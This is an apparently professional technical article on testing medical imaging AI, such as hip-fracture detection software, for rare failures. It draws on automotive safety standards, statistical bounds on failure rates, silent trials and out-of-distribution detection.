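In the 2022 audit of the same model, a radiologist found its weakness on abnormal bone by a simpler method, which was to look at all ten errors (nine missed fractures and one false alarm). The planned subgroup analyses had not revealed the problem, since the model's AUC was at least 0.988 in every age and sex group and at least 0.964 for every fracture type. Oakden-Rayner told the University of Adelaide that the risks "were only detected via audit".

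The model misread three of the six films with abnormal bone. If its ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 films, the probability of three or more landing in a given group of six would be about 1 in 4,600. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the radiologist chose the group after seeing the errors. But even if there had been 100 such groups to notice, the probability of a cluster this large in at least one of them would be only about 2%, so the cluster is probably real. Liu and colleagues recommend treating any such finding as a lead to be confirmed on a larger sample. They also advise giving the reviewer correctly read films for comparison, since a feature that appears in half of the errors means little if it also appears in half of the successes.

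This search takes a few hours of a specialist's time and finds triggers that already have a clinical name. It can't reveal a trigger that people don't see, such as a faint noise pattern from one type of detector. It also becomes impractical when a large test produces thousands of errors.

### Finding hidden subgroups by algorithm

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and three co-authors described the wider problem as hidden stratification: a category such as "fracture" or "collapsed lung" contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. Liu and colleagues reproduce their example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain (the treatment for a collapsed lung), and 0.77 on patients without one. The model had partly learned to detect the drain, so it was weaker on untreated patients, for whom a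 warning would matter most. In SOTIF terms, the trigger was the absence of a drain, which reviewers can easily overlook if they examine only the missed films.

Someone had to label the drains before anyone could measure that gap. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested whether an algorithm could find such groups without labels. They used 80% of 223,228 chest X-rays to train a model to detect an enlarged heart. For each remaining image, they took the model's prediction and a numerical description of the image from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on ordinary pictures and text. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups. The researchers fitted the groups on one tenth of the images and measured performance on another tenth, to avoid judging the groups on the images that had defined them.

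| | 17 groups from recorded data, such as age, sex and view | 15 groups found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from the rest | 8 | 11 |

The algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups, so the wide range of detection rates is less impressive than it looks. If someone sorted films only by whether the model flagged them, the model would detect 100% of the disease in the flagged group and 0% in the other, but the split would reveal nothing new about the patients. The most extreme group in the study is close to this. The model flagged nearly everyone in it, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. The advantage over ordinary subgroups is smaller when measured by AUC, which depends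 less directly on the threshold.

Two other results are more persuasive. The researchers planted artificial marks in a copy of the data, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, and made both more common in patients with the disease. The algorithm separated all four combinations of line and tag without any information about the marks. In the real data, one of the groups on which the model performed worst contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, using only the group label, and its balanced accuracy on known pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which the model correctly detects disease and correctly clears patients without it. The gain is modest, and only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, but the result shows that a group the algorithm finds can correspond to something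 physical.

Some groups had no explanation in the recorded data. In one of them, the model found only 22% of the enlarged hearts, and no age range, disease or type of view distinguished the patients. More generally, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that the algorithms find differences, but the resulting groups may mean nothing to a clinician. The groups also depend on the tool. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung disease, compared with none before, but the link with body weight disappeared.

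Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, suggest why such tools may miss problems with image quality. Developers train image models to ignore differences in sharpness and noise, so a description taken from such a model may omit those differences. Halimi and colleagues instead used a Fourier transform to measure how strong the patterns in each X-ray were at each scale, from coarse to fine, and grouped images with similarly shaped profiles. They tested models for three lung conditions on images from four collections. AUC consistently varied more between these groups than between random groups, at times nearly twice as much.

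Images with very unusual profiles often had much worse results, but in a Spanish collection their results were better for two of the three conditions. An unusual profile is therefore a reason to inspect a group, but doesn't prove that the group is unsafe. For the hip software, this method might reveal a detector that blurs fine cracks, whereas CLIP would be more likely to pick out visible objects such as splints.

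### Corrupting images and generating rare cases

Developers can also create difficult inputs. The simplest way is to take films with a known diagnosis, change the contrast, add noise or blur the image, and check whether the result changes. The known diagnosis still applies unless the corruption hides the fracture from everyone, so developers don't have to wait for a true answer. Combining mild changes is the counterpart of combinatorial testing in cars. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends going beyond image quality and documenting tests with severe metal artefacts and abnormal anatomy before live use.

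The result depends heavily on which changes the team chooses. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) compares two medical studies that both reported AUC before and after a change. One altered microscope images of kidney tissue to deceive the model, and the other tested a chest X-ray model on a different dataset. Both studies said they measured robustness, although a model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

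Good performance on corrupted images can also mislead. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) reports tests of a CT classifier on 52 patients from an outside dataset. The classifier's AUC was 0.47 on the original images, no better than guessing, and rose to between 0.64 and 0.75 after the researchers added simulated noise. They attribute the change to the model's sensitivity to its input and warn against concluding that noisier scans are better. A team that tested only the noisy versions might have missed the classifier's worse performance on the original scans.

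*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared simple corruptions with synthetic images designed to show how an image would have looked under different conditions, such as a patient's chest X-ray taken on another scanner. The generative model encodes an X-ray as a set of numbers, then decodes those numbers with a different scanner label to produce a new image. The patient's anatomy should stay largely the same while the scanner's characteristic appearance changes.

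To check this, the researchers trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on films from only one of two makes of scanner, and tested them on real films from the other make. The real change in performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on synthetic films, compared with 0.30 for the best simple corruption. Performance fell substantially when classifiers trained on the other make were tested on Philips films, and the simple corruptions underestimated the drop. Performance improved in the other direction, which only the synthetic films predicted.

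Part of the 0.93 probably reflects the contrast between these two directions. A measure based only on the classifiers' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, gave 0.49 for the synthetic films and 0.13 for the best corruption. Blurring also predicted the size of the improvement in the second direction about as accurately as the synthetic films did. In mammography, the synthetic images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size, particularly for one older scanner. The method is therefore better for deciding which scanner to worry about than for predicting a failure rate.

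The method's main limitation for finding unknown scenarios is that its generative model was trained on images from every scanner it imitated. The method saves the team from collecting labelled pneumonia cases for each scanner, but it can't show the effect of a scanner whose images nobody has collected. A generator trained on very few hips with Paget's disease may also draw them wrongly, and the hip software might then fail because the image is unnatural. A failure on a synthetic film therefore indicates only a potential triggering condition until a real film confirms it.

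### Running silently on live patients

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a hospital runs the software on its current patients but hides the results from staff. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that this stage has received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical studies. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on the method, said in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that the project's members would like silent trials to become mandatory.

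The method can reveal problems that are hidden in archived data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists inputs that fail to arrive, exclusions that work differently in real time, delays and an impractical number of alerts. An archive also tends to contain films that someone chose to keep and label, whereas a live feed includes images such as a child's film sent by mistake or one with half the hip missing.

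In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a team in England's health service ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode, reviewed its output afterwards and used the findings in a safety case. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month silent trial in 2025 of a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. On 884 notes, the system performed worse than in tests on older records. The researchers attribute this to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. The system and the human reviewers agreed on the severity of the side effects in only 62% of notes.

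Those researchers needed people to check the notes, but a silent trial is simpler when the outcome becomes known without manual review. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at a London children's hospital that predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. The hospital could check each prediction once the child went home.

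For hip fractures, the usual shortcut is to compare the software with the radiologist's report and investigate disagreements. This finds fractures that the radiologist saw and the software missed, but not those that both missed. The shortcut is therefore likely to be weakest for patients with deformed bone, the group the team is worried about. The team can reduce the problem by following up a random sample of patients whom both cleared. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome that correlates with the final one. For the hip software, this could be a second X-ray or a return to hospital within two weeks.

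The other difficulty is that a trial may be too small to reveal the problem. In the illustrative figures used earlier, 1 in 1,000 patients has both a fracture and undiagnosed bone disease, and the software misses 40% of these fractures. At a hospital that examines 5,000 patients a year, a three-month trial would include only one or two such patients, and the software would probably miss none of their fractures. If twenty hospitals of that size used the software for a year, they would examine about 100 such patients, and the software would miss about 40 of the fractures.

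A silent trial also can't show how the software affects people, because nobody sees the result. For example, it can't show whether a trainee would trust the result too much or a doctor would overrule it.

### A search procedure for the hip software

The makers of the hip software should first set aside part of their labelled films. If they search all their films and fix what they find, they will have no independent films left to show that the fixes work. The films they search must not be training films. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that a deep-learning model usually fits its training data almost perfectly, so there would be few errors to study.

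A sensible order starts with the cheapest search:

1. A radiologist reviews every error on the search films, alongside a sample of correct results.
2. Two grouping algorithms sort the same films, one by general appearance and one by fine and coarse patterns. The radiologist inspects the worst groups.
3. The team runs the software, with its threshold fixed, on films from hospitals that supplied no training data, and repeats the first two steps there.
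4. Engineers corrupt or synthesise films to test the suspicions that have emerged, and to try scanners and combinations that are rare in the archive.
5. Several hospitals run the software silently.

The order of these steps is a judgement, since no study has compared the searches on one device. A company that knows it will sell to hospitals with unfamiliar scanners might reasonably start with the third step.

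The team also needs a rule for what counts as a new trigger, because any large set of films contains clusters of errors that arose by chance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* defines an error slice as a group whose members are as similar as possible and on which the model's average error exceeds its average for the whole population by a set margin. For a SOTIF trigger, the team should also require that the error is hazardous, that the condition isn't already in the hazard table, and that the higher error rate recurs on new films.

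Suppose the software misses 100 of 2,000 fractures in the search films, or 5%, and the makers have decided to investigate any group with at least twice that rate. An algorithm finds a group of 80 fractures of which the software missed 16, or 20%. The radiologist notices that most of these films show the frame of a splint fitted by an ambulance crew. The team collects 150 new films of fractures with the same splint, and the software misses 24, or 16%. A small fall was expected, because the algorithm picked out the first group for its high miss rate, but the new rate is still more than three times the overall one. Engineers then digitally remove the frame from the missed films. If the software now detects most of the fractures, the frame is probably the trigger. If it doesn't, the splint may only be a sign of a particular kind of injury, and the team keeps looking for the trigger.

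The next step depends on the specified operating conditions. The hip software's table of operating conditions doesn't list splints, so the find exposes a gap in the specification. The team has to decide whether the device should accept films with splints at all before it spends money on retraining. If the table had already included splints, this would be a performance problem, and the team would return to the specification only if the risk was too high. If a confirmed trigger's risk meets the acceptance criteria, the team only adds it to the list of known scenarios.

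Liu and colleagues describe a similar decision after the 2022 audit. The auditors proposed monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed hips and, if more cases confirmed the weakness, excluding these patients from the intended use.

Some groups will fail the test for a trigger because nobody can describe what their members have in common. The makers can't write an exclusion for such a group, since a radiographer couldn't recognise it. Bissoto and colleagues recommend keeping these films as a difficult test for later versions of the model, and sending a specialist any new images that fall into the group. Errors on these films still count towards the device's failure rate.

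## How many cases are needed to support a claim about rare failures

Developers can't show that no unsafe scenarios remain, however long they search, so they also need evidence that the remaining failures are rare enough. In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion sets how much harm is tolerable, and a validation target sets how much testing would support a claim to have met that criterion.

### From tolerable harm to a test

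ISO's worked example is an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the developers start from a benchmark, here the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. If the result is a million km per collision, the acceptance criterion is at most one unintended braking per million km, and the validation target is a distance the test cars must cover without any unintended braking.

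Developers can justify a benchmark by comparing the new system with what exists. GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", requires it to be at least as safe as comparable systems, and a positive risk balance requires it to prevent more harm than it causes. Minimum endogenous mortality instead sets an absolute limit, derived from the natural death rate. Under the ALARP principle, developers reduce a risk until reducing it further is no longer reasonably practicable. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes acceptable risk as a judgement about benefits and costs that regulators usually make on society's behalf.

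The makers of the hip software could reasonably compare its rate of missed fractures with that of present care, because doctors miss fractures too. An absolute limit is better for errors that the software adds, such as a result for the wrong hip. In either case, ISO 14971 requires the makers to weigh the overall residual risk against the benefit.

To test against a limit on harm, the makers have to convert it into a limit on something they can count. ISO's example divides the tolerable rate of harm by the share of errors that lead to harm. If the makers will tolerate one serious harm per 100,000 patients from wrong-hip results, and 1 in 10 such results causes serious harm, they can tolerate one wrong-hip result per 10,000 patients.

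*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* objects that ISO's formula covers only one kind of error, although several kinds may cause the same harm and would have to share the limit. It also criticises ISO for assuming that the proportion of errors that cause harm is known from field data, because that proportion can depend on the system. If doctors came to trust the hip software and caught fewer of its errors, the proportion might rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, which would halve the tolerable error rate.

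The same paper notes that ISO 21448 does not require a manufacturer to quantify risk. But a team that describes a failure only as "unlikely" cannot tell when it has tested enough.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the software gives a wrong-hip result for a share p of patients, and that cases are independent. The probability of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a test of n cases produces no failure, a large p is implausible, because such a long clean run would have been very unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of a clean run is only 5%:

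(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
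|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The makers of the hip software therefore need about 30,000 cases without a wrong-hip result. That number depends on the confidence level, which ISO does not specify. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's own example uses 67%, which would require about 11,000 cases. At 99%, the makers would need about 46,000. Betschinske and colleagues warn that lowering the confidence level without a good reason could look like negligence.

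The upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits as cautious estimates can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a new model has no failures in 300 cases, which gives an upper limit of 1%. A team that treated 1% as the new model's failure rate would choose an older model known to fail in 0.5% of cases, although the new one might be far better.

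A test that allows no failures also rejects many good devices. If the software's true failure rate were 1 in 30,000, a third of the permitted rate, it would have only a 37% chance of passing a 30,000-case test. To have a 95% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 600,000. The makers can allow one failure if they decide this in advance, but the test then needs about 47,400 cases.

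Studies of common failures can't realistically aim to observe zero cases. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed a liver problem, the upper limit on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group like this, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

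Missed fractures need the same analysis, since the hip software misses 5% of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists non-inferiority tests as one method for such comparisons, which check that a new arrangement is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose doctors miss 4% of fractures with or without the software, and the makers want to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. A standard calculation shows that a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing needs about 4,750 fractures in each group. If 1 patient in 10 has a fracture, each group needs about 47,500 patients.

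### When a test ends in a failure

Suppose the first wrong-hip result comes at case 10,000, and the engineers find and fix the cause. They then have to decide how long the next test should be. Littlewood and Wright studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997). The bibliography of ISO 21448 includes their paper, and Betschinske and colleagues trace the standard's formula for test distance to it.

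The reactor's owner wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). This takes about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. One proposal was to treat software repaired after a failure as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the evidence of unreliability from the first failure, and that even unrepaired software would eventually pass if tested repeatedly. In a test at 95% confidence, a device whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

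Their first rule sets a total number of demands across all the tests. The total must reach 6,635 after one failure and 8,402 after two. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software needs another 5,635 demands without a failure, which is more than the original test required. If it comes at the very end of the first test, the software needs 2,033 more. Under the same rule at 95% confidence, the hip software's failure at case 10,000 would require about 37,400 further failure-free cases.

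Littlewood and Wright prefer a second rule because it addresses how likely the software is to work without a failure over a given period, which is what users want to know. A 99% bound doesn't give that probability, since it leaves a 1% chance that the failure rate is anywhere above the limit. Under the second rule, every failure makes the next test longer than the one before, however late the failure came.

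Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright give no credit for the fix, because the fault may have caused only a tiny part of the risk. They acknowledge that their model also leaves out the possibility that a repair makes the software worse. This matters more for a trained model, because retraining it to fix one error can change its output on many other films. After retraining, a cautious team would require at least 30,000 new cases, even if the first rule allowed fewer.

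A team also cannot keep extending a failed test until the result looks good, because this gives a bad device extra chances to pass. Sequential tests avoid this problem by setting rules in advance for checking results as they arrive. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that the best-known sequential test reduces the minimum amount of testing needed to pass only if developers accept that it will usually reject a good system.

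### Rare groups and the overall rate

Even 30,000 cases without a failure can't rule out a high failure rate in a small group of patients. Suppose 1 patient in 2,000 can't lie on their back, so staff take the X-ray from behind, which reverses left and right in the image. About 15 of the 30,000 patients would be in this group, and 15 cases without a failure give an upper limit of 18% on the group's failure rate. The software could therefore give a wrong-hip result for nearly one in five of these patients and still fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients overall. At a hospital where 1 patient in 200 needed an X-ray from behind, the same software would fail on about 1 patient in 1,100.

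To lower the group's limit to 1%, the makers need 300 cases without a failure. If they tested patients as they arrived, they would have to examine about 600,000 people to find that many. A hospital with 5,000 hip patients a year would take 120 years, and twenty such hospitals would take six. The makers therefore have to look for these cases directly, for example by searching many hospitals' archives for films taken from behind.

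A test set built this way has a much higher proportion of rare cases than ordinary practice, so the makers have to reweight the results. In this illustration, they test 10,000 cases, including 300 films taken from behind.

| Group | Share of patients in practice | Cases tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film taken from behind | 1 in 2,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| All others | 1,999 in 2,000 | 9,700 | 0 | 0% |

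The raw failure rate is 6 in 10,000, which is six times the limit. To correct it, the makers multiply each group's failure rate by its share of real patients and add the results:

(1/2,000 × 0.02) + (1,999/2,000 × 0) = 0.00001

The estimate is now 1 in 100,000, well within the limit. This method, called importance sampling, counts each rare case as a sixtieth of a case because the group makes up 3% of the test but only 0.05% of patients. The extra rare cases don't replace ordinary ones, however. The 9,700 cases from other patients had no failures, but that gives an upper bound of only about 3 in 10,000 on their failure rate, so the makers still need some 20,000 more of these cases.

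Reweighting also requires a good estimate of how common each group is. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a system's performance separately for each situation and combining the results with explicit beliefs about how often each situation occurs. Betschinske and colleagues found no published use of importance sampling to shorten road trials. They think the main obstacle is that a route has too many characteristics to describe how common each combination is. The hip makers can count films taken from behind more easily, but they can't weight a trigger that nobody has identified.

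Even if the overall rate is correct, it may be unfair to the small group, because 2% of its members still get a result for the wrong hip. The makers could instead set a limit for each group. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, point out that a limit met in every condition also holds for any mix of them, as long as the cases within each condition resemble those in real use.

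Testing each group separately requires a lot of data. If 50 groups were each tested at 95% confidence, some of the results would probably be wrong. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results that an argument relies on. Each group would then need about 690 failure-free cases, instead of 300, to support a 1% limit on its failure rate.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

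None of these calculations shows how many patients have a condition that the makers have never encountered. A partial answer comes from a method that *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) credits to Good and Turing, and which Good published in 1953. Suppose specialists review 20,000 cases, sort them into types by their unusual features, and find 12 types that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next case is of a new type is:

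types seen exactly once ÷ number of cases = 12 ÷ 20,000 = 0.06%

To see why, imagine removing one of the 20,000 cases at random. Its type would be missing from the remaining cases only if it were one of those 12, so the probability is 12 in 20,000. The probability that the next patient has a type of case missing from the review is almost the same. If hospitals use the software on 500,000 scans a year, that amounts to about 300 patients a year. This figure is rough, because a count of 12 could easily have been 6 or 21 by chance, which would correspond to about 150 or 525 patients.

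A new type isn't necessarily unsafe. The makers can estimate the rate of failures on new types in the same way, by counting only the single-case types on which the software failed. If it failed on 2 of the 12, the estimate is 2 in 20,000, or 50 patients a year who have an unfamiliar condition and get a wrong result. Two cases are very little evidence, but the estimate gives the makers some idea of the scale of the problem.

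The answer also depends on how the specialists define a type. If they record all splints as one type, splints may appear 40 times, but if they record each model separately, several models may appear only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect with data from body-worn movement sensors. Dividing 14 activities into 78 types put a larger share of the data into types with few examples.

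Pal and colleagues also sorted 275 hospital admissions by main diagnosis and found that about 95% belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure from finely divided sensor data and concluded that poor coverage is a general problem in machine learning. The matching figures are weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose how finely to divide each dataset, and 275 admissions are too few to give many diagnosis codes five examples each. The hip team should define its types before counting them, and make each type narrow enough that the software is likely to behave similarly on all its cases.

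Even with fixed types, the estimate may be too low. *Forking* (2026) checked it on text by measuring how often a familiar short sequence continued in a new way. The estimates were 86% to 94% of the measured rates. Hospital records, like natural text, are not made up of independent draws.

### Dependent cases, doubtful labels and changing patients

Patel and Jung show how much it matters whether cases are independent. They studied a detector that finds cars in laser-scanner data and tested whether it stayed within an error limit when conditions changed, for example from clear weather to rain. When they treated every frame as a separate case, 168 of 240 comparisons were conclusive. But successive frames can show the same cars half a second apart. When they counted each continuous recording as one case, only 5 comparisons were conclusive. They had too few recordings to confirm their strictest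 limits. Even a 1% limit would have required about 370 error-free recordings, and the larger dataset had fewer than 70 available for the test.

The makers of the hip software should likewise count patients, not films. If 30,000 films without a failure come from 10,000 patients, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Patients at the same hospital also share scanners and staff, so for some problems the number of hospitals matters more. If the software has no scanner-related problem at any of 20 randomly chosen hospitals, up to 14% of all hospitals could still have one.

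A clean run also means little if the reviewers would not have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the hip team's reviewers notice only half of all wrong-hip results, 30,000 apparently clean cases support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 5,000. The reviewers may notice an even smaller share of missed fractures in deformed bone.

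Every limit applies only to the kinds of patients and equipment in the test. If a hospital starts to admit more patients who can't lie on their backs, the makers can recalculate the overall rate with the new share, provided they kept separate results for that group. If the hospital buys a scanner that wasn't in the test, the makers need new films because they have no results to reweight.

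## Detecting inputs the device cannot handle and withholding a result

The hip software will sometimes receive a film that it can't read reliably, however thoroughly its makers test it. Some measures in clause 8 of the standard, such as improving the system or restricting its function, take effect before a patient arrives. The clause also lists handing over authority, which happens case by case, so the device has to detect when a person should decide, without having the right answer to check its own against.

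### What counts as a safe state

When an automated car can't continue, it is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is unlikely, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. Iqbal and colleagues describe designs that start this fallback when the system's confidence drops below a threshold. Car makers typically run the fallback on a separate chip so that it still works if the main perception software stalls.

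An automated car that meets conditions it cannot handle may be able to stop on the hard shoulder, but medicine has no equivalent fallback that works in general. Whether a device can safely do nothing depends on what happens to the patient in the meantime.

| Device | What happens if it gives no output | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader that checks a radiologist's finished report | The report stands, as it would without the device | Show "no result" |
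| Hip software that a doctor consults before the radiologist's report | The doctor may take silence for "no fracture" | State that the software did not assess the film and ask for an urgent reading |
| Software that sorts the reading queue | A patient with an unflagged fracture waits behind others | Move the film up the queue and set a time limit |
| Insulin pump that adjusts doses from a glucose sensor | Blood sugar may rise dangerously within hours | Return to a preset dose and sound an alarm |

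The right fallback can also depend on the patient's condition. A preset insulin dose is reasonable if the last reliable glucose reading was normal, but the pump should pause delivery if that reading was low.

When the hip software withholds a result, the screen must not look as it does for "no fracture", and it should give the reason and the next step. The hospital's system should also start a timer when it sends a film, because the hip software can't report a crash after it has crashed. If no response arrives within, say, ten minutes, the hospital's system requests an urgent reading.

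### Checking the input by rule

The simplest safeguard is a list of rules based on the operating conditions, with limits that engineers set directly from the specification. The software can check the patient's age, the type of image, the image's size and brightness, and whether it has a side marker.

A small classifier can catch images of the wrong type when their headers are misleading. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that clinics take medical images under standard conditions, with little variation in angle or lighting. Distinguishing retinal photographs from other images may therefore be fairly easy, and the study examines whether the task needs deep learning.

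Published results on such easy cases are very good. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a check that sorted 99 of 100 images correctly, rejecting one genuine MRI scan and accepting none of the 50 outliers. The outliers included photographs and X-rays but no brain CT scans or damaged MRI images. A chest X-ray system in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* rejected all 400 X-rays of bones elsewhere in the body. A similar check would stop a chest film sent to the hip software by mistake. It would probably not stop a film of a hip with Paget's disease, which meets all the rules for the right kind of image.

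### Scores for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input an anomaly score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) argue that the SOTIF process should lead to a safety requirement for such a detector, which they call a supervisor.

The simplest score uses the model's own output. A classifier produces a number v for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

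P(j) = e^(vⱼ) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_N))

anomaly score = 1 − the largest P

If the hip model outputs 2 for "no fracture" and 0 for "fracture", softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the anomaly score is 0.12. This score can miss strange images because softmax only compares the answers with each other. An image that looks little like either answer can still get a probability of 0.99 for "no fracture" if it looks even less like a fracture.

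Other detectors use more information:

- Energy adds up e^v over all answers before softmax turns them into probabilities. A small total suggests an unfamiliar image.
- Mahalanobis distance uses the features, the numbers with which the model describes an image internally. It measures how far they lie from the training average, relative to their normal spread. If a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is 3 units away.
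- Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the features lie from those of the most similar training images.
- The residual score measures how much an image differs from the average in directions in which the training images hardly vary. A method called ViM combines it with energy.
- Reconstruction error comes from a generative model that has learned to redraw ordinary images. The detector compares the original with the redrawn version.

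Engineers usually set the threshold by running the detector on ordinary images held back from training and choosing the value that accepts, for example, 95% of them. The device will then reject about 5% of ordinary images. This procedure doesn't show how many unusual images the device will catch, which engineers can measure only by testing it on unusual images.

### How well the detectors work on medical images

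*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent comparison, tested 24 detectors on three tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue samples, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The table gives average results for near outliers, which resemble the familiar images but show, for example, another type of tumour or a brain after a stroke. Here, the AUC measures how well each detector ranks outliers above familiar images.

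| Detector | AUC | Outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers of the network | 0.96 | 12% |
| ViM | 0.81 | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.79 | 51% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.72 | 63% |
| Softmax | 0.53 | 92% |
| Energy | 0.49 | 92% |

Softmax was barely better than guessing at detecting outliers, partly because the instrument classifier was more confident about some outliers than about familiar images. When it classified a frame as showing a grasper, its average probability was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames of robotic instruments in pig kidney operations.

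The best detector's 0.96 probably overstates how well it would detect the rare inputs that concern the hip team. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, this detector relies heavily on changes in equipment and staining, and it did much worse on images from the same scanner and institution that differed only in cell type. Diseased bone X-rayed on the hospital's usual machine is an outlier of that kind. The researchers also tuned the detectors on held-back images from the near-outlier collections, whereas a manufacturer has no examples of a condition nobody has identified.

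Other results also vary widely with the kind of outlier. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* reports an AUC of 0.53 for softmax on COVID-19 X-rays. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models*, a model for CT images of organs distinguished skin photographs from CT images with an AUC of 0.98, but microscope images of tissue with only 0.73. Both kinds of image look obviously different from CT scans to a person, though the researchers had shrunk all the images to 28 by 28 grey pixels. A reconstruction-based detector in *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* averaged 0.86, but its lowest score on X-rays, 0.63, was for a set labelled "No Anatomy". A team therefore can't assume that a detector will catch an outlier that looks obvious to a person.

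Even a perfect outlier detector would leave some errors, because a model can also fail on ordinary images. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) compared each chest X-ray that showed a disease with the most similar X-rays with and without it. When the X-rays without the disease were more similar, simple classifiers missed the disease in 30% of cases, compared with 17% otherwise. For the hip software, one such case would be the fracture whose broken pieces line up in a smooth curve. The comparison can't serve as an alarm during use, because it requires the true diagnosis.

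### Estimating uncertainty about a result

Uncertainty estimates indicate how likely the model is to be wrong about a particular image. The simplest is the margin, the distance between the model's score and the decision threshold. Test-time augmentation makes small changes to the image and checks whether the result changes. An ensemble compares the scores of several separately trained models. If five models give a film fracture scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.70, the average of 0.32 suggests no fracture, but the disagreement is a reason to withhold the result. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with different random parts switched off. With each method, engineers choose the cut-off by checking how often the model is wrong on labelled cases at each level of uncertainty.

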